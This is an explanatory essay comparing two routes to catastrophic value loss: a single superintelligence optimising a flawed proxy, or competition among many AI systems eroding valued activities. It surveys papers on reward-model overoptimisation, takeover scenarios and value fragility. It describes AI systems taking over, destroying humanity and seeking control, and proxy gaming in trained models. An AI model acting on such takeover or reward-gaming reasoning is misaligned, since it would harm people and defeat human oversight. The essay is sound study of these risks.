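# Two routes to losing human values: one superintelligence with the wrong objective, or many AI systems in competition

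## What the two routes are and where the ideas come from

Catastrophic value loss is the permanent loss of most of the good the future could have held, with or without human extinction. Researchers who study advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have described two routes to it. In the first, called misoptimisation, a single AI system gains dominant power and pursues an objective that leaves out or distorts what people value. In the second, called value erosion, many agents (AI systems, companies, states) compete, and the competition gradually removes valued things that do not help an agent win.

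The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) gave an example of misoptimisation in *Existential Risks*. People build a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human at almost every mental task, and ask it to solve a mathematical problem, but they mistakenly make a subgoal its final goal. The machine turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device and in the process kills the person who asked the question.

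An invented example shows how value erosion could happen. Thousands of firms hand their management to AI systems, and every system does what its owner asks. Some owners ask for profit but also for a few things that earn nothing, such as a company orchestra, long holidays and a laboratory for curiosity-driven research. Their rivals ask only for growth and grow a little faster, so lenders gradually move to them. The first group of owners see that they are falling behind, so they cut the orchestra and then the holidays. Later they give up their own role in decisions, because waiting for an owner's approval slows a firm down. The economy becomes enormous but consists of machines making things for other machines, even though no machine has disobeyed an instruction.

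### The basic terms

Alignment is how closely an AI system's goals match the wishes of the people it should serve. This definition doesn't specify who those people are. The systems in the story of the firms were aligned with their owners, but they may not have been aligned with humanity.

A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. According to Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2006), this agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and could exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxes and the allocation of territory. A superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart would qualify, as would a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic. A moral code would also qualify if everyone followed it, it rewarded people for following it, and it was detailed enough to coordinate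 all of society. A government of the entire Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach. A singleton can be good, bad or neutral, and it can contain as much variety as a liberal democracy does. Bostrom holds that all singletons can solve global coordination problems.

In a multipolar world, several independent agents hold comparable power and none can overrule the rest. The present international order is an example.

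The usual path from a multipolar world to a singleton is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to take control of the world against all opposition. Bostrom coined the phrase in its current sense in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he describes advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Either could occur without the other, since a state or a machine could hold such a lead and decline to use it, and a singleton could form by treaty. An AI could also do terrible harm without a decisive strategic advantage, because an attack that destroyed both humanity and the attacker would require a smaller advantage.

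### Bangs, shrieks and whimpers

The worry about machines with the wrong purpose is older than any of these terms. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh traces it through Norbert Wiener and Irving J. Good. Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, warned in 1960 against giving machines purposes that do not fit human intentions. Good, a mathematician, wrote about "ultraintelligent machines" a few years later. Kasirzadeh credits the discussion after 2000 to Eliezer Yudkowsky's informal writings and says Bostrom made it systematic.

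Bostrom's 2002 paper put both routes into a single scheme. It defined existential risk as the risk of an outcome that would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential", and sorted such outcomes into four categories. Three of the categories' definitions use his term "posthuman", meaning a stage of development far beyond present human capacities.

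| Category | What happens | An example from Bostrom's list |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out in a relatively sudden disaster | A badly programmed superintelligence annihilates humankind |
| Crunch | Human life continues but never reaches a posthuman stage | A misguided world government stops technological progress for good |
| Shriek | A posthuman world arises but realises only a narrow band of what is possible and desirable | A flawed superintelligence takes over and carries out its faulty goals |
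| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation arises, then evolves gradually and irrevocably until the things we value have vanished or nearly so | Evolutionary development erodes our core values |

Misoptimisation appears twice in this table because Bostrom sorted outcomes by how things end and how suddenly. The same engineering mistake is a bang if the machine kills everyone and a shriek if it runs the world badly for ever. Value erosion appears once, as the first of the whimpers. Bostrom thought it a serious concern for long-term strategy, even though it might take a long time to play out, because early choices could put civilisation on a path it could not later leave.

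The 2002 definition fits the bang in the first row awkwardly, because a superintelligence that wiped out humanity and colonised the galaxy would itself be intelligence that originated on Earth, with its potential intact. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) refers instead to the destruction of life's "potential for desirable future development". With "desirable" added, a thriving civilisation of machines counts as a catastrophe if nothing in it is worth having. But somebody then has to say what is desirable. Bostrom had already conceded in 2002 that without an answer nobody can tell which scenarios are shrieks, and the same holds for catastrophic value loss in general. People who care only about those alive today will count fewer catastrophes than people who value everything the future might have contained.

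Bostrom (2004) devoted a paper, *The Future of Human Evolution*, to value erosion; a draft had circulated as early as May 2001. He set sudden disasters aside and argued against what he called the Panglossian view, the belief that evolution, having produced minds and culture, will go on producing good things. In response, he described futures in which competition rewards agents without consciousness, or agents that do nothing except work. He did not predict such a future. He wrote that there was no strong reason for or against assuming that competition would favour it by default, but that if it would, only a singleton could prevent the outcome.

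The concept of a singleton entered the literature as a remedy for value erosion. The appendix to the 2002 paper introduces the term in the tenth of eleven steps towards an "evolutionary whimper". A society can tax its most ruthless competitors and subsidise people who spend their time on worthwhile but unproductive things. But unless every other society does the same, those that spend nothing on such subsidies will eventually outcompete it. Only a singleton, an agency with no rivals, can sustain the policy indefinitely. A superintelligence with faulty goals would also have no rivals, which is why Bostrom's 2006 note lists, as the main drawback of a singleton, that "all the eggs are in one basket".

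*Superintelligence* discusses both routes, but not equally. One line of argument traces how a leading AI project with a decisive strategic advantage could form a singleton, and includes a scenario of how an AI might take over. Chapter 11 covers multipolar scenarios. The singleton argument became the standard picture of AI risk. Ten years later, Kasirzadeh still described takeover by one superintelligence as the conventional view, widely regarded as the predominant one.

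### Where the fault lies

In misoptimisation, the fault lies in one agent's objective. If the people in Bostrom's example had given their machine the right goal, it would have left the solar system alone, even with the same power. In the story of the firms, fixing one agent doesn't fix the problem. If one of the growth-only firms had a more generous owner, it would fall behind and a rival would take over its customers. The fault can lie in the relations between the agents, meaning what each has to do to avoid losing to the others.

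AI researcher Andrew Critch calls patterns like this "robust agent-agnostic processes". In an essay, he describes them as processes that involve many agents but depend little on which agents carry out which parts. He gives wars and economies as obvious examples, and claims that at least a few such processes could threaten humanity's existence as automation improves.

One can object that the competition route also depends on some agents starting out with the wrong preferences. Bostrom's 2004 argument assumes that at least a few people, once they could run as software, would make many copies of themselves and give up leisure if that increased their numbers. Selection would then make such agents a growing share of the population. On this reading, value erosion is only misalignment spread over a population, and preventing it would mean making sure that no such agent ever exists.

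The same paper describes a second mechanism, to which the objection does not apply. Bostrom writes that powers that protect valued activities may foresee that they will lose and scale those activities back before anyone has overtaken them. Erosion can therefore begin without any change in values, even if every AI system faithfully serves its owner. This still requires a perceived threat, because if all the agents shared the same good values and knew it, none would have a reason to cut anything. Conflict between owners with decent aims might be threat enough, if each is unwilling to end up at the mercy of the others. Bostrom's argument does not settle how much erosion fear alone would produce with no ruthless competitor present.

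The loss also has to be permanent to count, and each route could make it permanent for a different reason. A singleton with bad goals could last because it can stop every challenge to itself, and Bostrom thinks surveillance and similar technologies could make one perpetually stable. In a multipolar world, the loss could last because nobody can stop the competition. Bostrom warned in 2002 that a competitive process of this kind could be difficult or impossible to halt once it is under way.

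### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh makes a different distinction that is easily confused with this one. Her decisive hypothesis is that the existential risk from superintelligent AI comes from abrupt, large-scale events that lead to extinction or unrecoverable decline. Her example is Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, which eliminates humans because they might switch it off and because their bodies contain usable matter. Her accumulative hypothesis is that smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an unrecoverable collapse. She compares this to the build-up of greenhouse gases, where each emission is minor.

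She illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. AI-generated propaganda has made public discussion nearly impossible, hackers control large numbers of household devices, surveillance is everywhere, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, governments are too busy with their own crises and broken infrastructure to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The scenario is partly meant to show that the harms studied in AI ethics and those studied as existential risks may be part of the same chain of causes.

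She raises the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She answers that today's world is far more tightly connected, and points to how COVID-19 grew from a regional outbreak into a global emergency. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks now spread widely, but weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, because the world economy recovered.

Her distinction is mostly about how the harm unfolds, but it also involves the number of AI systems. She lists three differences between the two hypotheses. The first is the source of the disturbance, which is either a single superintelligence or multiple AI systems. The other two are how the disturbance spreads (everywhere at once, or along particular paths between sectors) and how the catastrophe develops (immediate acceleration, or gradual accumulation). Her scheme therefore links one system with sudden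 disaster and many systems with slow decline.

The distinction between misoptimisation and value erosion is only about the cause, and it doesn't line up with hers. Her accumulative catastrophe is a breakdown in which the lights go out. Value erosion can happen without a breakdown, and in Bostrom's version the civilisation succeeds technically and economically but nobody is there to benefit. Her scenario also doesn't depend on competition selecting against things people value, since criminals, propagandists and spies do much of the damage.

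A single superintelligence could also cause a gradual loss of human values. Bostrom's 2006 note describes a superintelligent singleton that people living under it would hardly notice from day to day, because it would only enforce a few background conditions. He had in mind tasks like guaranteeing security, but his description doesn't require the machine's goals to be good. A machine with slightly wrong goals and no rivals would have no need to hurry. It could steer a civilisation off course over centuries, and people might never be able to identify a day when the catastrophe happened.

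Competition can be fast. Bostrom says in the 2004 paper that the "long run" in which competitors displace agents with better values may be quite short, especially among minds that run as software and can copy themselves. Such a population could double in days or less. As an illustration, if two kinds of mind start with one copy each, and the first doubles every three days while the second, which spends part of its resources on things it enjoys, doubles every four, then after sixty days there would be about a million copies of the first and about 33,000 of the second, or 3 per cent of the total.

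## How optimising a slightly wrong objective removes value

Bostrom's calculating machine has a goal that no person shares. Much of the research on misoptimisation concerns a less obvious case, where the machine's goal includes most of what people care about but the outcome is still very bad.

A proxy objective is the measurable goal that a system optimises in place of what its makers care about. People care about more things than anyone can write down or measure, so the proxy leaves something out. Resources are limited, so the omitted thing takes up land, energy, money or attention that the system could use to raise its score. A weak optimiser may never discover this, but a strong one will, and it will keep moving resources away from the omitted thing until none are left for it. This can happen without any hostility towards people, and the system may understand perfectly well what they would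 have preferred.

### An example with four goods

Suppose a society has 12 units of resources to divide among food, health, friendship and freedom, and the true value of a division is the sum of the natural logarithms of the four amounts. Each extra unit of a good then adds less value than the last, and the total falls without limit as the amount of any good approaches zero. The best division gives each good 3 units and has a value of 4.39.

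Now a machine makes the division using a proxy that ignores freedom. It leaves freedom 0.01 units, the least it can, and gives almost 4 units to each of the other goods. Together those three score 4.16 instead of 3.30, but freedom's contribution falls from 1.10 to −4.61, and the total falls to about −0.45. With freedom still at 0.01, the other three goods would need about 20 units each to bring the total back to 4.39, so the machine would have to make the economy five times as large to leave people as well off as before.

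Giving freedom even a little weight raises the total. If the proxy gives freedom 1 per cent of the weight of each other good, the machine allots it 0.04 units and the total is about 0.93. With 10 per cent of the weight the total is 3.11, and with half the weight it is 4.24. In this example, misjudging a good's importance by a factor of two lowers the total only slightly, but leaving the good out is ruinous.

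The damage depends on whether the goods can replace one another. If value is just the total number of units, twelve units spread over three goods are worth as much as twelve spread over four, so omitting the fourth good loses no value.

### The theorem

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proved a general version of this. In its model, a human wants more of each of L attributes of the world, and a physical constraint limits how much of them there can be at once. The human gives a robot a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes and rises with each of those. The robot then changes the world step by step, and the proxy either reaches its maximum or, if it has none, rises without limit. Each attribute has a minimum value.

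The first result is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy is at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the robot could reduce it slightly to increase an attribute in the proxy and raise its score, so the state would not be final.

That may be harmless if the floors are high. The second theorem gives a necessary and sufficient condition for incompleteness always to be disastrous. For any level of utility, the set of possible states that are at least that good must be compact, which loosely means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. If this condition holds, the human's utility will end up below any given level if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough, whichever attributes are chosen and whichever optimisation method is used.

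Diminishing returns are the usual reason the condition holds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility that a little more of it brings, divided by how much of the constraint it uses up. They show that the condition holds if utility and the constraint are both sums over the attributes, each attribute's sensitivity shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows, and the amount of the constraint used up by each extra unit of an attribute never approaches zero. In the example with logarithms, a good's sensitivity is one divided by its amount, so it shrinks as the amount grows, whereas it stays at one when value is a plain total.

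However, leaving goods out of the objective can lose value even when utility is a simple sum. The paper's own example is a content recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, but the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, so the more there is of one good, the more of the others must be given up to increase it further. The best outcome is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the designers reward only the sum of revenue and engagement, and nothing can fall below zero, those two end up at about 7.1 each, the other two fall to zero, and the total is 14.1. An omission loses no value only if the goods are interchangeable in the resources they require as well as in what they are worth.

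The theorem also assumes that the robot is the only agent changing the world, so the model fits a system that already has dominant power much better than one that runs a single website. It assumes too that the proxy never reaches a point where more is useless, and that nobody edits it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that relaxing their assumptions can remove the danger. If the robot holds every omitted attribute constant, any gain in the proxy is a real gain, but it is hard to hold constant many things that nobody has listed. Alternatively, the human can keep replacing the proxy with one built from the attributes that currently matter most. That works if the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react, and doesn't interfere with the updates. A machine that nobody can overrule could change the world too fast for people to react and could interfere with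 the updates.

### Errors of addition

A proxy can also be slightly wrong because it rewards something worthless. The invented example can illustrate this with a fifth item, paperclips, which are worth nothing to anyone. The table gives the true value of the division the machine chooses.

| How value and the proxy work | Best possible | Proxy omits one good | Proxy adds paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
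| Sum of logarithms | 4.39 | −0.45 | 3.50 |
| Plain total | 12 | 12 | 0 |

In the first row, paperclips have the same weight in the proxy as each real good. The machine gives them a fifth of the resources, and the loss is moderate. In the second row, paperclips have only 1 per cent more weight than each real good, but the machine spends all 12 units on them and leaves nothing for the real goods. This happens because the proxy uses plain addition, so each extra paperclip adds as much as the last. The same plain addition made the omission harmless.

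*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses one such error, rewarding a means as though it were an end, which designers could easily make. In its main example, an agent can stay at an instrumental goal, which is useful only for reaching something else, or try for a terminal goal that carries a very large reward. Trying for the terminal goal commits the agent to a very long stay in an ordinary state. If the proxy gives even a small reward for being at the instrumental goal, the agent gets a higher average reward by staying there forever. Similarly, a person who enjoyed looking at their savings a little too much might never buy the house they were saving for. The paper traces the error to confusing how good a situation is in itself with how much good it can lead to, which is easy to do when rating something like having money.

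### What experiments measured

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how a proxy used in practice fails as a language model is optimised more strongly against it. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Because human judgements were too expensive to collect at the scale needed, the researchers replaced people with a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimised a language model against each proxy while tracking the score the gold model gave its answers.

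They used two methods. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that it scores higher. The researchers measured optimisation by a distance d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is a standard measure of how far the optimised model's answers have moved from the original model's. The gold score R followed these formulas:

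- Best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

α describes the early gain and β how strongly the gain reverses. Under both formulas, the gold score rises, peaks and then falls while the proxy score keeps rising. The best-of-n formula peaks at d = α/2β, and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, so it was a prediction beyond n = 1,000.

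Larger reward models and more data reduced the damage. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but did not over-optimise more, although this finding comes from only two model sizes. Penalising the model for moving away from its starting point had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

According to Gao and colleagues, the score falls instead of levelling off mainly because the proxy has to score answers unlike any in its training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may go on rewarding length long after it stops helping. They compare this with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, in which the proxy leaves out relevant features, and note that its curves look very similar. Well-behaved random noise in the proxy cannot explain the fall, because selecting on a noisy measure still brings some real improvement.

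These experiments used older models from the GPT-3 family, which the researchers considered too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately. They warned that their laws might not hold for systems that could. The gold model also replaced people entirely, so the experiments did not measure the gap between what people choose and what they really want. The formulas imply an unlimited loss at extreme distances, but no experiment went nearly that far.

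In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu, Park and colleagues (2024) later found the same pattern in methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The formula from reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for the length of answers did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

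Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In their theoretical model, the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the permitted KL divergence. They tested the predicted dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The square root of log M explained about 95 to 99 per cent of the variation in peak performance, though log M without the square root fitted about equally well for the smallest proxies.

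The law implies that adding data improves safety very slowly. Doubling the gain would require raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, such as from a thousand to a trillion. But the law also describes steady improvement for developers who stop optimising at the right point. The harm in these experiments came from optimising a given proxy too far, and nothing in them forced anyone to go that far.

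### How much a designer would have to specify

A very capable machine might go that far by itself. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study a machine with a fixed objective that scores outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. The machine learns how its world works, then chooses the plan that scores highest.

One definition of catastrophe uses two baselines. A robot that acts at random falls over, and the world stays roughly as it was. A superintelligent robot that pursues a random objective rearranges the world into something meaningless. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the two, so in this model only a capable robot can cause a catastrophe.

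Their main theorem sets a minimum on the information about the designer's preferences that a safe objective must contain. This minimum is roughly the information needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by 1/p, where p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about whichever outcome is easiest to achieve, if it tried. The 1/p factor matters because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible, and so has to supply many alternatives. For an AI agent that maintains a company's software, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that there might be millions or billions of alternatives.

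These figures depend on the strong assumption that the value of each outcome is independent of all the others, so a machine that learns one famine is bad learns nothing about the next. In an extension, outcomes come in groups of equal value, and Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement stays just as large if all the outcomes in a group are equally attainable. But a capable machine could almost always reach some outcome in a broad enough group, even if most of the others were out of reach. Then p would be close to 1 and the requirement would shrink enormously. The theorem is therefore less worrying if a machine can generalise well from what people have told it about their values.

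The paper also proves Goldilocks' Law, which states that however little information the designer can provide, the machine can do better than acting blindly by optimising some proxy to a limited extent. This agrees with the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured. The catastrophe theorem applies only to objectives that the designer fixes in advance, so it leaves open whether a machine that keeps learning from people would be safe.

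### Value fragility

These results leave open whether human values are the kind that break when a machine gets them slightly wrong. Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* argues that they are, claiming that any future not shaped by goals inherited in detail from human morality "will contain almost nothing of worth".

Yudkowsky supports this by imagining minds that each lack one human value. A mind with nearly all our values but no sense of boredom might replay a single perfect experience forever. A mind that wanted the feelings people enjoy, but didn't care whether the feelings were true, might feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. A mind that cared about everything except conscious experience would make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky admits that he doesn't know whether such a mind is possible. He claims that there is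 more than one value whose loss would be fatal, but not that this is true of every value.

One objection is that this view is parochial, and that alien minds could find worth in goals of their own. Yudkowsky replies that he would welcome a strange civilisation full of beings he could never understand. But he thinks the wish for variety and strangeness is itself a human value, and a machine without it would have no reason to produce them. Another objection is that any successful mind would need something like boredom because it has to explore. He answers that a machine exploring efficiently would try only enough options to find a good one and then repeat it.

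His examples persuade only people with certain values. Someone who believes that only the total amount of pleasure matters might not object to one perfect experience repeated for ever, because for them experiences can replace one another, as the goods could in the plain total. But the same person would lose everything they value to the machine that left out consciousness. Value fragility is therefore partly a claim about which things people regard as irreplaceable, and so far the case for it consists mostly of thought experiments.

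The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has restated the claim so that it applies to any two agents. If their values would differ slightly even after careful reflection, a future optimised intensely for one agent's values will by default be worth little to the other. This implies that even your neighbour's ideal future might be almost worthless to you. Likewise, a future run by humans might be worth little to a machine with slightly different values, which would give the machine a reason to seek control.

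Carlsmith doesn't treat the claim as established. He separates it from the question of whether minds that start out different would reach the same values by reflecting, because if many of them did, small errors in a machine's character might not matter. He also thinks it matters how hard an agent optimises. Even mild pursuit of paperclips produces little that people want, but paperclips are very far from human values. If a machine instead tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly odd versions of these concepts, it is much less clear how hard it would have to optimise before its behaviour became terrible.

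### Would a machine leave people a share?

A powerful machine might not optimise so hard. Carlsmith regards it as a substantial assumption that intelligence will lead all advanced agents to maximise some quantity. A machine might care about how it acts as well as about results. It might also get 99 per cent of what it could ever want from a small amount of resources, and so have little reason to take more from anyone.

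A single unlimited goal can outweigh many modest ones. A machine might have a hundred goals that the resources of one city could satisfy, and one goal that always benefits from more. It would satisfy the hundred and then spend nearly everything else on the one. A machine may not have such a goal, but if it does, moderation in its other goals would not be enough to limit the resources it uses.

Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that a machine truly indifferent to sentient life would destroy all of it that came from Earth. Like the paperclip maximiser, such a machine would have other uses for what people depend on. Yudkowsky argues that needing only a small share of the solar system's resources would not be enough to save people. The Earth intercepts less than one two-billionth of the Sun's light,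 which he compares to $77 of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune. He points out that Arnault will not send you $77 just because he can afford it.

The comparison shows that a machine wouldn't have a reason to spare people merely because doing so would take few resources, but it might have some other reason. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has argued that a machine may well care about people a little, as humans care a little about the wishes of animals that have no power over them. Because sparing people would take so few resources, caring a little might be enough for the machine to do it. Still, Christiano also put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent.

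Yudkowsky and Soares answer this in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on their book's website. They say that a machine that behaves well 95 per cent of the time is not therefore 95 per cent kind, because alignment is not a single scale. A machine could have many preferences that slightly resemble human ones, and most of them would not lead it to give living people resources to use as they wish. Soares thinks it moderately likely that a machine would care a tiny bit about something like humans, but he says it might satisfy this preference by building an improved imitation, much as a person who likes cows might prefer to design better ones.

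This is a good reason not to count on a machine's kindness, but it doesn't show how likely the right sort of kindness is. Christiano's argument is about care for what existing creatures themselves want, which an imitation would not satisfy. The disagreement is about whether training would produce that kind of care, and neither the theorems nor the experiments with reward models address that question.

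A superintelligence might cause a catastrophic loss of value even if it left humanity the Earth and the sunlight that reaches it. Everyone alive might live well, but the rest of the Sun's energy, and that of other stars, might never support any good lives.

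## How competition selects against what people value

The energy of other stars could also go to waste if no superintelligence is in control. If many agents compete for it, most of it will go to the kinds that spread fastest, and these may do nothing worthwhile with it. This happens through selection, which biologists first described in living things but which doesn't require genes or bodies.

The biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for natural selection: members of a population differ, later members resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks uses web browsers as an example. Browsers differed in what they could do, each version built on the one before, and people switched to the ones that worked better. Google's Chrome spread, while Microsoft's Internet Explorer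 became slow and failed on many websites. Microsoft eventually based its replacement on the same technology as Chrome. Later members can resemble earlier ones because rivals imitate them, even without offspring, so the three conditions can also hold for companies, laws, musical styles and AI systems.

### The Price equation

An equation named after George Price describes how the average of a trait changes in a population. As *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* explains, it divides the change into two parts. Selection is the change that occurs because some parents have more offspring than others, and transmission is the change that occurs because offspring don't perfectly resemble their parents. In symbols:

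Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is the amount of the trait that a member has, and z̄ is the population's average. The member's relative success is w, so a member with w = 1.1 leaves 10 per cent more offspring than average. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of success and the trait, which is negative if members with more of the trait tend to leave fewer offspring. E(w Δz) is the average difference in the trait between offspring and their parents, weighted by the parents' success.

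In the Price equation, the "parents" can be this year's firms and the "offspring" the same firms a year later, measured by size instead of number. The equation applies to learning and culture as well as genetics, and *Studying Language Change Using Price Equation and Pólya-urn Dynamics* uses it to study changes in language.

In an invented example, an economy has two groups of firms of equal total size. One group spends 10 per cent of its income on things that earn nothing, such as a company orchestra. The other spends nothing on them, so the average is 5 per cent. Over a year, the first group grows by 10 per cent and the second by 20 per cent. The selection term is then about −0.22 percentage points, and the average falls to 4.78 per cent even though no firm has changed the share it spends. If the owners in the first group also notice that they are falling behind and cut their spending to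 8 per cent, this adds a transmission term of about −0.96 points, and the average falls to 3.83 per cent.

In this example, firms' fear of losing lowers the average more than four times as much as actual defeats do. Transmission could also push the average up. If enough firms founded orchestras once they became rich, the average could hold steady or rise even while selection kept lowering it.

The equation can't predict which of these will happen, because it only splits a change that has already occurred, or that someone has assumed, into parts. *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings* also points out that the equation's structural assumptions limit its scope. In the standard form, for instance, each offspring has one parent, but an AI system may draw on several predecessors.

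### Outsourced minds and endless work

Bostrom's 2004 paper describes two futures in which selection removes what people value. In one, that of the "mindless outsourcers", some people have their brains scanned in detail, become software, and make many copies of themselves. Engineers then learn to separate minds into modules and to connect modules from different minds. To do their accounts, a person can rent an arithmetic module instead of knowing arithmetic. Later they rent a language module to put their thoughts into words, and finally an executive module that reads their goals and makes their decisions. Those who prefer to think for themselves are like hobbyists who knit their own cardigans. They produce less than the others, who gradually outcompete them.

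Competition could produce a society of intricate structures, some much cleverer than any human, in which nothing is conscious, even if nobody decides to abolish consciousness. Bostrom compares these structures to corporations and states, which most people value only for what they do for their members. He does not object to minds made of silicon, as long as they are conscious and their welfare matters.

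The scenario depends on whether modules built separately can work well together, an engineering question that nobody can yet answer. If an arithmetic module works well only with a language module made to fit it, and both need a matching executive, whole minds would remain competitive. Bostrom accepts that this is possible, but suggests that human-like minds may be the best design only for brains made of neurons, which cannot copy a module at will or send large amounts of data to one another. The scenario also assumes that a network of rented modules would not be conscious.

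His other scenario, "all work and no fun", doesn't need that assumption. The workers may be conscious, but they do nothing except repetitive labour that improves some economic measure in its eighth decimal place. Humour, love, games, art and friendship have disappeared because they no longer help anyone to compete. The tendencies that lead people to enjoy such things were useful to their ancestors, but may not stay useful.

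Bostrom calls agents that keep consciousness and activities worth having for their own sake, even at some cost in efficiency, eudaemonic agents.

### Why the past is a poor guide

Bostrom thinks evolution's past success supports the Panglossian view much less than it seems to. Suppose that on 99.9 per cent of planets where life begins, it dies out before intelligent beings appear. Every intelligent observer would still live on one of the remaining planets and look back on a long history of success. People would see the same history whether evolution usually went well or almost never did.

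Bostrom also argues that humans live in an evolutionary disequilibrium, meaning that their desires don't maximise their number of descendants under present conditions. A man who wanted as many children as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as he could, but few men do. If technology and society stopped changing, human desires would probably adapt, through genes or culture. Bostrom cites the Hutterites, a religious community that opposes birth control, whose women had nine children on average.

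Average income has risen because the economy has grown faster than the population, which helps to explain why people have time and money for things that don't pay. Human populations grow slowly, partly because people want few children and partly because children take many years to grow up. Software minds might have neither limit, since a copy is an adult as soon as it starts running. Their population could outgrow any economy until their average income was barely enough to live on. Expansion into space wouldn't prevent this, because even at the speed of light, the resources within reach would grow only as a power of time, and a population that keeps doubling would eventually outgrow them.

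Some activities that look useless might survive as signals. A peacock's huge tail shows that he is healthy enough to grow and carry it, and people may use wit or music to show qualities that are otherwise hard to observe. But much of the display in nature serves to attract mates, which software doesn't need in order to reproduce. An auditor might also be able to inspect a mind directly, just as lenders rely more on bank statements than on expensive watches. Any display that did survive might have no value in itself. Bostrom's example is the macho posturing that leads to gang violence.

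### Dying out and holding a shrinking share

Bostrom distinguishes two senses in which eudaemonic agents could be "outcompeted". They could lose their resources to rivals until none of them were left, or they could survive indefinitely, perhaps without declining in number, while their share of the world's population and wealth kept falling. He regards the second outcome as a disaster too, because the rivals would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported better lives.

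A smaller share isn't always a loss, though. If unconscious robots double the size of an economy and the eudaemonic agents' share falls from all of it to 60 per cent, those agents still have 20 per cent more than before. Bostrom likewise says that agents with no worthwhile experiences could be useful if they add more than they take. The share matters most once the total is fixed, as it is for all the matter and energy that anyone will ever reach.

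People who want worthwhile lives to continue could pay for them, but a free market may still provide too few. A million people might all want such lives to exist in the distant future, but each knows that their own contribution would make almost no difference, so each spends the money on something else.

### How fast the share falls

A simple model, offered here as an illustration, can put a speed on this. Suppose valued activities cost eudaemonic agents a fraction c of their growth rate, while their rivals spend nothing on such activities. When the rivals have doubled their resources n times, the eudaemonic agents have doubled theirs only (1 − c)n times. The odds, meaning the ratio of eudaemonic resources to rival resources, are then:

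odds after n doublings = starting odds × 2^(−cn)

The odds halve every 1/c doublings, so if c is 5 per cent, they halve every 20 doublings. If the eudaemonic agents start with a 99 per cent share, the odds are 99 to 1. These become even after about 6.6 halvings, so the share falls to 50 per cent after about 133 doublings. If growth ends after 100 doublings, the odds are still about 3.1 to 1, and the eudaemonic agents hold about 76 per cent.

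| Cost c | Share after 10 doublings | After 100 doublings | After 1,000 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98.9% | 98.0% | 8.8% |
| 5% | 98.6% | 76% | practically zero |
| 20% | 96.1% | 0.01% | practically zero |

For a given starting share, the outcome depends only on c times n. If c is 1 per cent, 500 doublings reduce the share as much as 100 doublings do when c is 5 per cent. The decline is hard to notice at first. When c is 5 per cent, the share is still above 92 per cent after 60 doublings, but it is below 9 per cent after 200. A higher starting share delays the decline but doesn't prevent it. With the same c, a starting share of 99.9999 per cent would take about 400 doublings to fall to half.

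Physical limits may leave room for fewer doublings than that. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, and the Sun's output is roughly 20 trillion times greater, so energy use could double about 44 times before reaching it. The other stars in the galaxy would allow about 35 more. If a group grew 5 per cent more slowly than its competitors, its share would fall from 99 per cent to about 96 per cent after 44 doublings, and to about 86 per cent after 80.

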